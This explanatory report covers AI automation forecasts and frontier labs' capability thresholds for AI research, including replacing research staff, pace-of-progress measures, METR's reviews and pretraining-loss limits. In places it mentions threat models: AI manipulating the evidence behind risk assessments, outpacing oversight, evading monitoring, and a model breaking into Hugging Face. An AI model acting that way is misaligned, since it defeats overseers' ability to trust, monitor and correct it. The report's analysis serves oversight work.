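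A simple version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, for uplift to reach 20. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months. But if current uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the wait for an uplift of 20 is about 44 months. When a quantity grows this fast, an error in measuring its current level can change the forecast more than the exact choice of threshold.

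That is one advantage over time horizons, which the group used before. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. However, time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Current estimates of uplift rely partly on surveys of AI companies' staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

### AGI as a share of the economy

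Some definitions of AGI also refer to economic work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify the unit of work. The AI in the original 100-worker example can do 54% of the work measured by wages and 47% measured by hours, so the choice of unit could decide whether it qualifies as AGI.

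The charter's success criterion is fairly strict, since the systems must outperform people and need little help. But it names no base year, so once people had moved to other work, a company could argue either that its systems had passed the halfway point long ago or that they had not yet reached it.

The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a very different definition of AGI, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits. In October 2025 the two companies announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

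Profit is much easier to measure than a share of work, but it is a bad measure of what AI can do. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a chatbot would reach $100 billion in total after ten years even if the chatbot never improved. A company with far better AI might never reach that total if competitors forced it to sell at cost. The words "able to generate" also mean that someone would have to forecast the profits before they arrived. An expert panel could avoid these problems, but its members would still have to agree on what to count.

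Revenue has similar faults as a definition, though it can be useful for forecasting. AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies from about $20 billion in late 2025, assuming it grows 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group notes that it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. At that growth rate, a threshold of $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only about 20 months, so the choice of threshold matters less than whether that growth can continue.

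Forecasters who use a percentage of jobs must also decide which jobs to count and which year's jobs to use as the base. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a forecast that gave a 25% chance by 2027 of AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". One offered to bet on a related claim about 50% of such jobs, but only if the count included new positions that arose by 2030 and the two sides first defined "knowledge work".

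### Writing a question that resolves

A forecasting question resolves when someone can declare the answer yes or no. A question about a share of work needs to specify the unit, the base year, the data source, the success criterion and the judge. "Will AI be able to do half of remote work by the end of 2030?" specifies none of these. The table gives one possible version that specifies all five.

| Part of the question | Possible wording |
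|---|---|
| Unit and scope | At least 50% of paid hours in US occupations that people can do entirely remotely |
| Base year | Employment and hours in 2026 |
| Data source | O*NET's August 2026 task list, with time shares published before the question opens |
| Success criterion | Experts accept at least nine of ten attempts without edits, and the AI and the checking cost less than a worker |
| Judge | A named organization with no stake in the answer, and a named substitute |

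The judge can't test every task, but can draw a random sample in which a task's chance of selection is proportional to the hours people spend on it. The percentage of sampled tasks that AI passes then estimates the share of hours spent on tasks AI can do, with no further weighting. With 400 tasks and a result near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points. The question should say that it resolves on the test result, because the true share will remain uncertain.

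Even this test would give the wrong result on some tasks. An AI that succeeds 90% of the time would still fail the nine-in-ten rule on about a quarter of tasks, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would pass on more than a third. More attempts would reduce these errors but require more grading. Ten attempts at each of 400 tasks already produce 4,000 pieces of work to grade, and GDPval's experts needed over an hour for each comparison.

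A cheaper option is to ask about something that a survey already measures. For example, forecasters could predict whether generative AI will save at least 10% of US work hours in any quarter of 2028, according to the series by Bick, Blandin and Deming that gave 2.2% for mid-2026. This would cost almost nothing to resolve, but the survey measures how AI is used, not what it could do. Epoch AI points out that predictions which ignore deployment can be hard to falsify, since the strongest sign that AI can automate a task is that somebody has already automated it with AI. Forecasters who want an early warning may still have to pay for the test.

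People may interpret a forecasting question differently even when its terms are carefully defined. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of growth in effective compute. Some participants' explanations suggested that they had understood it differently. Asking forecasters to apply the definition to two or three invented cases before they answer would reveal some of these misunderstandings.

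The question should also cover what happens if governments or companies slow AI down. In 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters discovered that they hadn't been clear about this. According to their documentation, they allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A question with that condition needs a rule for cancelling it if a slowdown occurs, and someone to decide whether one has occurred.

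A single measure can still turn out to be a bad choice. When the group checked the predictions in *AI 2027*, it found that its largest error was on public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, although AI seemed to the group much more prominent than a year earlier. The group wondered whether it should have picked another measure. That may be right, but anyone whose prediction has failed has a reason to blame the measure. Asking about the same milestone in both hours and wages from the start would make it easier to tell a wrong forecast from a badly chosen unit.

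## Laboratory thresholds based on replacing research staff

An AI company's capability threshold needs to mark a danger, whereas a forecaster can pick a milestone because it is easy to check. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no threshold of that kind. Their automation thresholds concern AI research, mostly the companies' own.

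### Why the thresholds are about AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a broader concern about AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, where it expects AI to be relatively strong and finds the ability easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on many other dangers at once, and very quickly.

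A measure of AI's share of the whole economy would barely change if AI replaced the research staff at the leading AI companies. Suppose 10,000 Americans do research at these companies, about 0.006% of a workforce of 160 million. Even if each earned 20 times the average wage, an AI that took over all their work would add only about 0.1 percentage points to AI's share of the wage bill. Taking over every cashier's work wouldn't help anyone build a better model, but it would add far more to that share.

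OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets general conditions that also favor thresholds for automating research over thresholds for automating the wider economy. A capability gets its own thresholds only if it could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment could do damage on that scale, but probably over years, which would give governments time to respond. OpenAI included self-improvement because AI abilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse.

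There is also a practical reason. For most dangers, a company has to allow for outsiders who get better results from a model than its own testers did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes an exception for AI research, because Google doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into it than Google does. Google can therefore use its own experience of how much AI speeds up its research as evidence.

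### What each company's threshold requires

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to identify the main risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

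Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no entry-level step. A model crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The policy also has a separate test based on the pace of AI progress. The policy's web page, last updated on December 2, lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

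Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, sets the threshold at a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops the models the framework covers.

OpenAI has two levels. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they could do in 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognize by either a superhuman AI research scientist or a large, lasting speedup. These definitions date from April 2025 and may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had found that an upcoming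 model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Threshold | Unit | Cost condition | Human help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All research scientists and engineers | Up to five times what they cost | None from research staff |
| Google, version 3.1 | Any team that improves AI | About what the team costs | None from the team |
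| OpenAI, High | Effect on every researcher's work | None in the definition | Researchers keep working, with AI as an assistant |

The cost conditions can affect whether AI meets a threshold. If a researcher costs $600,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $2 million, the AI meets Anthropic's condition but not Google's. This difference might not last long, because at the 94% yearly fall that Korinek and McKelvey estimated, AI prices drop fivefold in about seven months.

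Anthropic's wording also seems to require more computing power than Google's. If a company has 50 research teams and enough chips to run AI replacements for only ten of them at a time, its AI could replace any team but not the entire staff. The word "any" in Google's wording is also ambiguous. It most naturally means whichever team one picks, but it could also mean at least one team. The difference matters because AI might be able to replace a team that cleans training data long before it could replace one that invents new training methods.

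OpenAI's High level doesn't require AI to replace anybody. AI could reach it by adding as much to each researcher's output as a good engineer would, even if it couldn't do the researcher's job, or even an engineer's, from start to finish. If an assistant's day of work counts the same as a researcher's, the High level corresponds to AI doing half of the total work. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, which would be 75%. OpenAI may still not be far above the High level, because an agent's day may be worth much less than a mid-career engineer's. As described earlier, OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

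The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Google recommends security at level 4 of a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute, but says the whole industry would have to adopt it. Anthropic recommends similarly strict measures for the industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. It commits to an outside review of any risk report that covers a model that crosses the threshold and omits important information. It would also delay development if it were clearly ahead of its competitors and lacked a strong argument that its AI was safe.

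### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level threshold. Its models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

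Five of the 16 participants didn't choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. By its account, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

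METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey in detail. One of the most serious problems is that the answer options were coarse. A respondent who thought there was a 1% chance of crossing a safety threshold had to give the same answer as one who thought there was a 49% chance, even though a 49% chance would be alarming.

The framing may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The table with the key question also had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the framing and Anthropic's follow-ups with five participants minor problems. It found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic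 contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-ups could correct errors in just one direction. Some of the other eleven might also have changed their minds if Anthropic had contacted them.

METR also considered the sample size a minor problem. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and none had expressed doubts, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't make people better at judging what AI can do. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR was especially skeptical that staff could judge the upper limit of a model's abilities after spending little time with it.

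Two steps in Anthropic's argument would have been weak even with a perfect survey. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence for it, such as comparisons between AI and human experts in each field. Anthropic also inferred from the lack of full automation that the risk was low. METR objected that progress might become dangerously fast even if people still chose the direction of research, with AI running every experiment and analyzing every result.

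METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

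Anthropic responded mainly by agreeing to correct its account of the survey. It told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although the company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". So 15 participants, not 16, had put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report accordingly and dropped two criticisms from an updated version of the review. Their agreement at the time allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, but it neither did so nor made any redactions.

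For future surveys, METR recommended using neutral wording, recruiting more participants and either adding a "<1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage. These changes would be easy to make. METR also suggested tracking quantities that might reveal a change earlier, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

Later assessments drew on more kinds of evidence. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do, so METR also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests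 of its own. The final judgment was still subjective, but it depended much less on one question put to 16 people.

Outsiders have had less opportunity to check OpenAI. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside organization had evaluated.

### Nearly all of the work, but not all of the staff

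AI could do almost all of a laboratory's research work without being able to "fully substitute" for its research staff. A hypothetical laboratory has 100 research staff: 20 entry-level researchers, 60 experienced ones and 20 team leaders. AI can do all of the entry-level work, 95% of the experienced researchers' work and 70% of the leaders' work, or 91 of every 100 hours (20 + 57 + 14). This AI would cross Anthropic's 2025 threshold but not its 2026 one, nor Google's if every team has a leader. If the staff could spend all of their time on the other 9%, and the laboratory had enough computing power, it could do up to 11 times as much research as before.

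The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does a large part of the work, though how large depends on the criterion. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main software. But *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" only 26% of the company's AI research and development. Leading work is presumably a much stricter criterion than writing its code. Yet Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its separate threshold for the pace of progress, which would mean that research can speed up greatly long before AI replaces the people who do it.

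Staff also take on new duties as AI arrives, such as directing AI agents and checking their results. Anthropic's wording has no base year, so the AI apparently has to match the current job, including these duties. OpenAI avoids this by comparing researchers with their 2024 baseline, but that comparison gets harder every year because few researchers work as they did in 2024.

A few remaining duties could keep an AI below the threshold for a long time. Research engineers may negotiate for computing time, interview job candidates or brief a regulator, and an AI that can't do these things can't fully substitute for them, even if it does all the science. Anthropic reduces this problem by defining the threshold by what its models "would be able to" do, so the company can't stay below it just by keeping people on. But the policy doesn't list which duties count. A company could add a duty its AI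 can't perform to its engineers' jobs to stay below the threshold, or move that duty to another department if it wanted to advertise its AI.

Writing a fixed list of duties before the test would make both harder. The company could then let AI run several complete projects for a month or more, with researchers watching but not helping, and have an outside organization compare the results with those of similar human projects. This would be expensive, but it would test the wording far more directly than asking staff to imagine the outcome.

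### The argument for waiting until AI can replace everyone

There is a good case for the strict wording, which requires full replacement, because the policies are about the danger that arises when AI research no longer needs people. Researchers who do part of the work have to understand some of what the AI is doing, so they may notice a flawed experiment or stop a project. Anthropic warns that, beyond its threshold, AI might produce much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, and reviewers would have to consider whether AI had manipulated the evidence. OpenAI is concerned that, at the Critical level, new abilities could emerge too fast for its current oversight, and people might lose control of the AI.

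Theft is another reason, because a thief with plenty of chips but no skilled researchers would gain much more from a model that can do all of the research than from one that needs experts for the last 5%. Google recommends exceptional security at this level because a stolen model could quickly help whoever controls it build far more powerful ones.

But people can lose track of the research well before AI replaces them. If AI does 99% of the work in a laboratory that used to need 1,000 researchers, ten people remain to oversee what 990 used to do. Each has under five minutes to check what once took a researcher a full day, and less if the laboratory uses AI to do more research than before. Their presence could keep the laboratory below the threshold even if they understand very little of what happens there.

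The strict wording therefore describes the danger well but gives little time to prepare for it. OpenAI's High level is explicitly meant to provide that time, because the company wants to make major progress on safety research and security before it reaches the Critical level. Anthropic's entry-level threshold could have served the same purpose. Version 3.4 says only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

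### What the law counts

No major AI law appears to use a share of work, or the replacement of staff, as its trigger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. A regulator can check operations and revenue from a company's records without judging what its AI can do.

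A staff-replacement threshold could still gain legal force indirectly, because the California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, and so does OpenAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and that document applies only the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. Whether a company is legally bound by its own threshold may therefore depend on which document contains it.

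## Laboratory thresholds based on the pace of AI progress

An AI company can also set a threshold on how fast its models improve, instead of on how much of the research AI does. If its models start to improve twice as fast, its safety staff have half as long to prepare for each new ability, whether or not AI could replace all its research engineers. A pace threshold doesn't require a list of tasks, and a company can't stay below it by adding duties to a job description.

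### Three definitions of faster

The table compares the pace thresholds of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the same versions of their policies as before.

| | Required pace | Compared with | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | The rate it would expect, and the fastest it has sustained without significant help from AI | Monitors all critical development work, researches stronger security, publishes reports for outside review |
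| Google | Substantially faster, with no multiple | Historical rates | Adds safeguards before release and before high-risk internal use |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times as fast for several months | 2024 | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic counts a pace as sustained if it lasted at least three model generations. AI research automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but that hasn't happened yet.

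"Twice as fast" is easy to misread because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Growth of 18 times is only about 1.3 times the normal pace, since 9 to the power of 1.3 is about 18. At five times the normal pace, OpenAI's figure, effective compute would grow about 59,000 times in a year.

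### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Cotra explains why in two steps.

Half of the progress in a normal year comes from extra computing power, and faster researchers don't make chips arrive sooner. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the total gain to be 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as normal.

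Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, in which case the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. To triple it, researchers must work nine times as fast. For this example:

pace of progress = ½ + ½ × √(researcher speedup)

| Researcher speedup | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Growth in effective compute in a year |
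|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 times |
| 1.6 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 12 times |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 14 times |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 81 times |
| 81 | 9 | 5 | 59,049 times |

So doubling everyone's productivity adds only about a fifth to the pace of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) similarly estimated that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

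Newer estimates are much higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, applied several economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

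Cotra's own estimate in November was about ten times. It is above nine because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is fast, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because Cotra worked backward from the assumption that progress had already doubled, and staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

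The square root is also a guess. If experiments were a hard bottleneck, faster researchers would not speed up progress. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the recent speedup rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

### Measuring the pace with an index

Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so Anthropic tracks what its models can do. A single benchmark doesn't work for long, because the best models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by a method that exam boards use, called item response theory, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. In its simplest form:

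expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Statisticians fit all of these numbers at once, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. The pace of progress is the slope of the best capability scores, in points per year. Comparing slopes only makes sense if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level, which is hard to check.

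Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and calculated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could be above or below Anthropic's threshold of 2.

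Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because the index understates Anthropic's older models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Another choice is whether to count unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

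dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. The difference matters because a jump fades from the average. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year and gets 8 extra points once, from an unusually large model. Its pace looks 1.5 times as fast over one year but less than 1.2 times as fast over three.

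Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, but not in the fourth, which was based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported without qualification that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, which readers could easily take to cover every kind of ability.

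### How Anthropic crossed its threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a less certain answer. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. That figure can accurately be described as "less than 2" or "about 2", but only the first description suggests that the company has time left. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

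On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress. That makes the threshold a better warning, but it also means two companies with identical models could disagree about whether they have met it because one is more optimistic about its next model.

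### AI, staff or computing power?

A company could double its pace by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, but Anthropic's threshold excludes both because it is meant to capture the feedback loop described earlier, in which AI speeds up its own development. A company with enough money can buy chips faster for a year or two, but this doesn't compound in the same way.

METR's staff guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the historical rate, compared with 1.9 times with AI, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.6. Anthropic's wording refers to both the historical rate and "the rate we'd expect", so it matters which one the company uses as the baseline.

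More computing power is a rival explanation. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) suggested that the Mythos jump might come from a rise in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

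A new training method is harder to rule out. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that this first acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may have come from the same change in training a year later.

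This is a good objection, and METR partly accepts it, since its staff think other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Their reasons for crediting AI with most of the later acceleration are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The next year should help distinguish between the explanations. A new training method would make the line steeper once, whereas AI that improves AI should keep making it steeper unless something else holds progress back. A company could also take the newest AI tools away from randomly chosen teams for a month and compare their work with that of other teams. But this would measure productivity, so the company would still need a formula like the one above to draw conclusions about progress.

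### When AI only keeps progress from slowing

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if it would slow down without AI. Suppose a company has always gained 15 points a year. The easy ideas have now run out, so it would gain only 5 without AI, but with AI it still gains 15. Progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI, but the company stays below the threshold because its pace hasn't changed.

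One good reason for this rule is that safety staff have as much time between generations as they used to. Another is that the company can measure the 15 points, whereas the 5 is a guess about a world without AI, and a company could guess higher to stay below the threshold.

But the rule doesn't measure how much a company depends on AI. In the example, AI already supplies two-thirds of the progress, so people may understand much less of the research than before. If the next model supplies 25 points instead of 10, the pace doubles within one generation, and the threshold gives no warning until the company expects that doubling. Anthropic's other test, full replacement of the research staff, wouldn't detect this dependence either as long as some of the work still needs people.

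The rule is therefore sensible for a threshold about speed, but it leaves a gap that a second measure should fill. Anthropic already publishes a suitable one, the share of its AI research that AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this share, along with how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides its computing power. In the example, the share would rise while the company's index scores stayed on the old trend line.

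### Limits based on pretraining loss

Measuring a slope requires several models, so some researchers would prefer to limit a quantity that a company can measure on a single model. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how the pretraining loss of the company's models had changed since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

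Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which are listed in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. A company can change its loss by designing its training or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger.

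Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how much the first drawback matters.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so they can compare slopes but not levels, and a common limit would mean something different at each company. In the pilot forecasting study mentioned earlier, METR had already rejected text prediction as a measure for similar reasons, so forecasters had to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models. The experts who took part in the study gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

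Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination is harder to game than any single measure, but the companies would still have to agree on what to do when the measures give conflicting results. The choice of measure may become a legal one, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people.

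### OpenAI's fivefold level and the two-month proposal

In May 2026, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI's Critical level comes too late, is too vague and leaves the decision to OpenAI. By the time the level applies, six months at five times the 2024 pace will have produced two and a half years' worth of progress, or more if the pace keeps rising. The critic also objected to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.

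The strongest criticism is that the threshold is vague. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a "generational model improvement", but it previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it the following April. The step took about 14 weeks if it ended with the announcement and 31 if it ended with the release, so a fifth of it could be three weeks or six. OpenAI also doesn't say how many months "several" means.

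The criticism that OpenAI's fivefold threshold comes too late is fair if the threshold is meant as a warning, but OpenAI has the lower High level for that. A company has some reason to set a threshold high if it promises to halt its own development there. Anthropic's threshold is much lower, and crossing it in November did not oblige the company to stop. Still, five times the pace seems late for a halt, because oversight would have to keep up with everything that happens as the pace rises from two to five times.

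The critic proposed that OpenAI instead halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The critic called the exact length somewhat arbitrary and cared more about having a concrete commitment.

The proposal is clearer than OpenAI's wording, but it needs more detail. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours in November. At the current rate of doubling, AI would reach 350 hours about 13 months after that, around the end of 2027. The critic had hoped it would take roughly two years from May. If "two months" meant every hour on the calendar, the date would be about seven months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay it by about nine months, if success rates fall as steeply with task length as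 GPT-5's do.

Measuring such a long horizon would also be difficult. If METR paid people $100 an hour, one person's attempt at a 350-hour task would cost $35,000, and 50 tasks with three people each would cost over $5 million. The attempts would take two months, during which the horizon would grow by almost half. An evaluator could estimate the times instead, as METR already does for most of its new tasks, but a company facing a halt would dispute the estimates.

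The proposal also might not give an earlier warning than a pace threshold. Anthropic declared that it had crossed its own pace threshold when the best public models were at 27 hours, about a year before the two-month mark. A halt at two months would probably come before the pace of progress increased fivefold, but after the doubling that Anthropic treats as dangerous.

The demand for an independent judge applies to any measure. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can assess a pace threshold if a company gives them its internal data. But Anthropic could redact the evidence, so the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. If the threshold used a time horizon, an evaluator could publish results for any released model without the company's permission. This is the proposal's main advantage, but it wouldn't extend to unreleased models, which are the ones doing the research.
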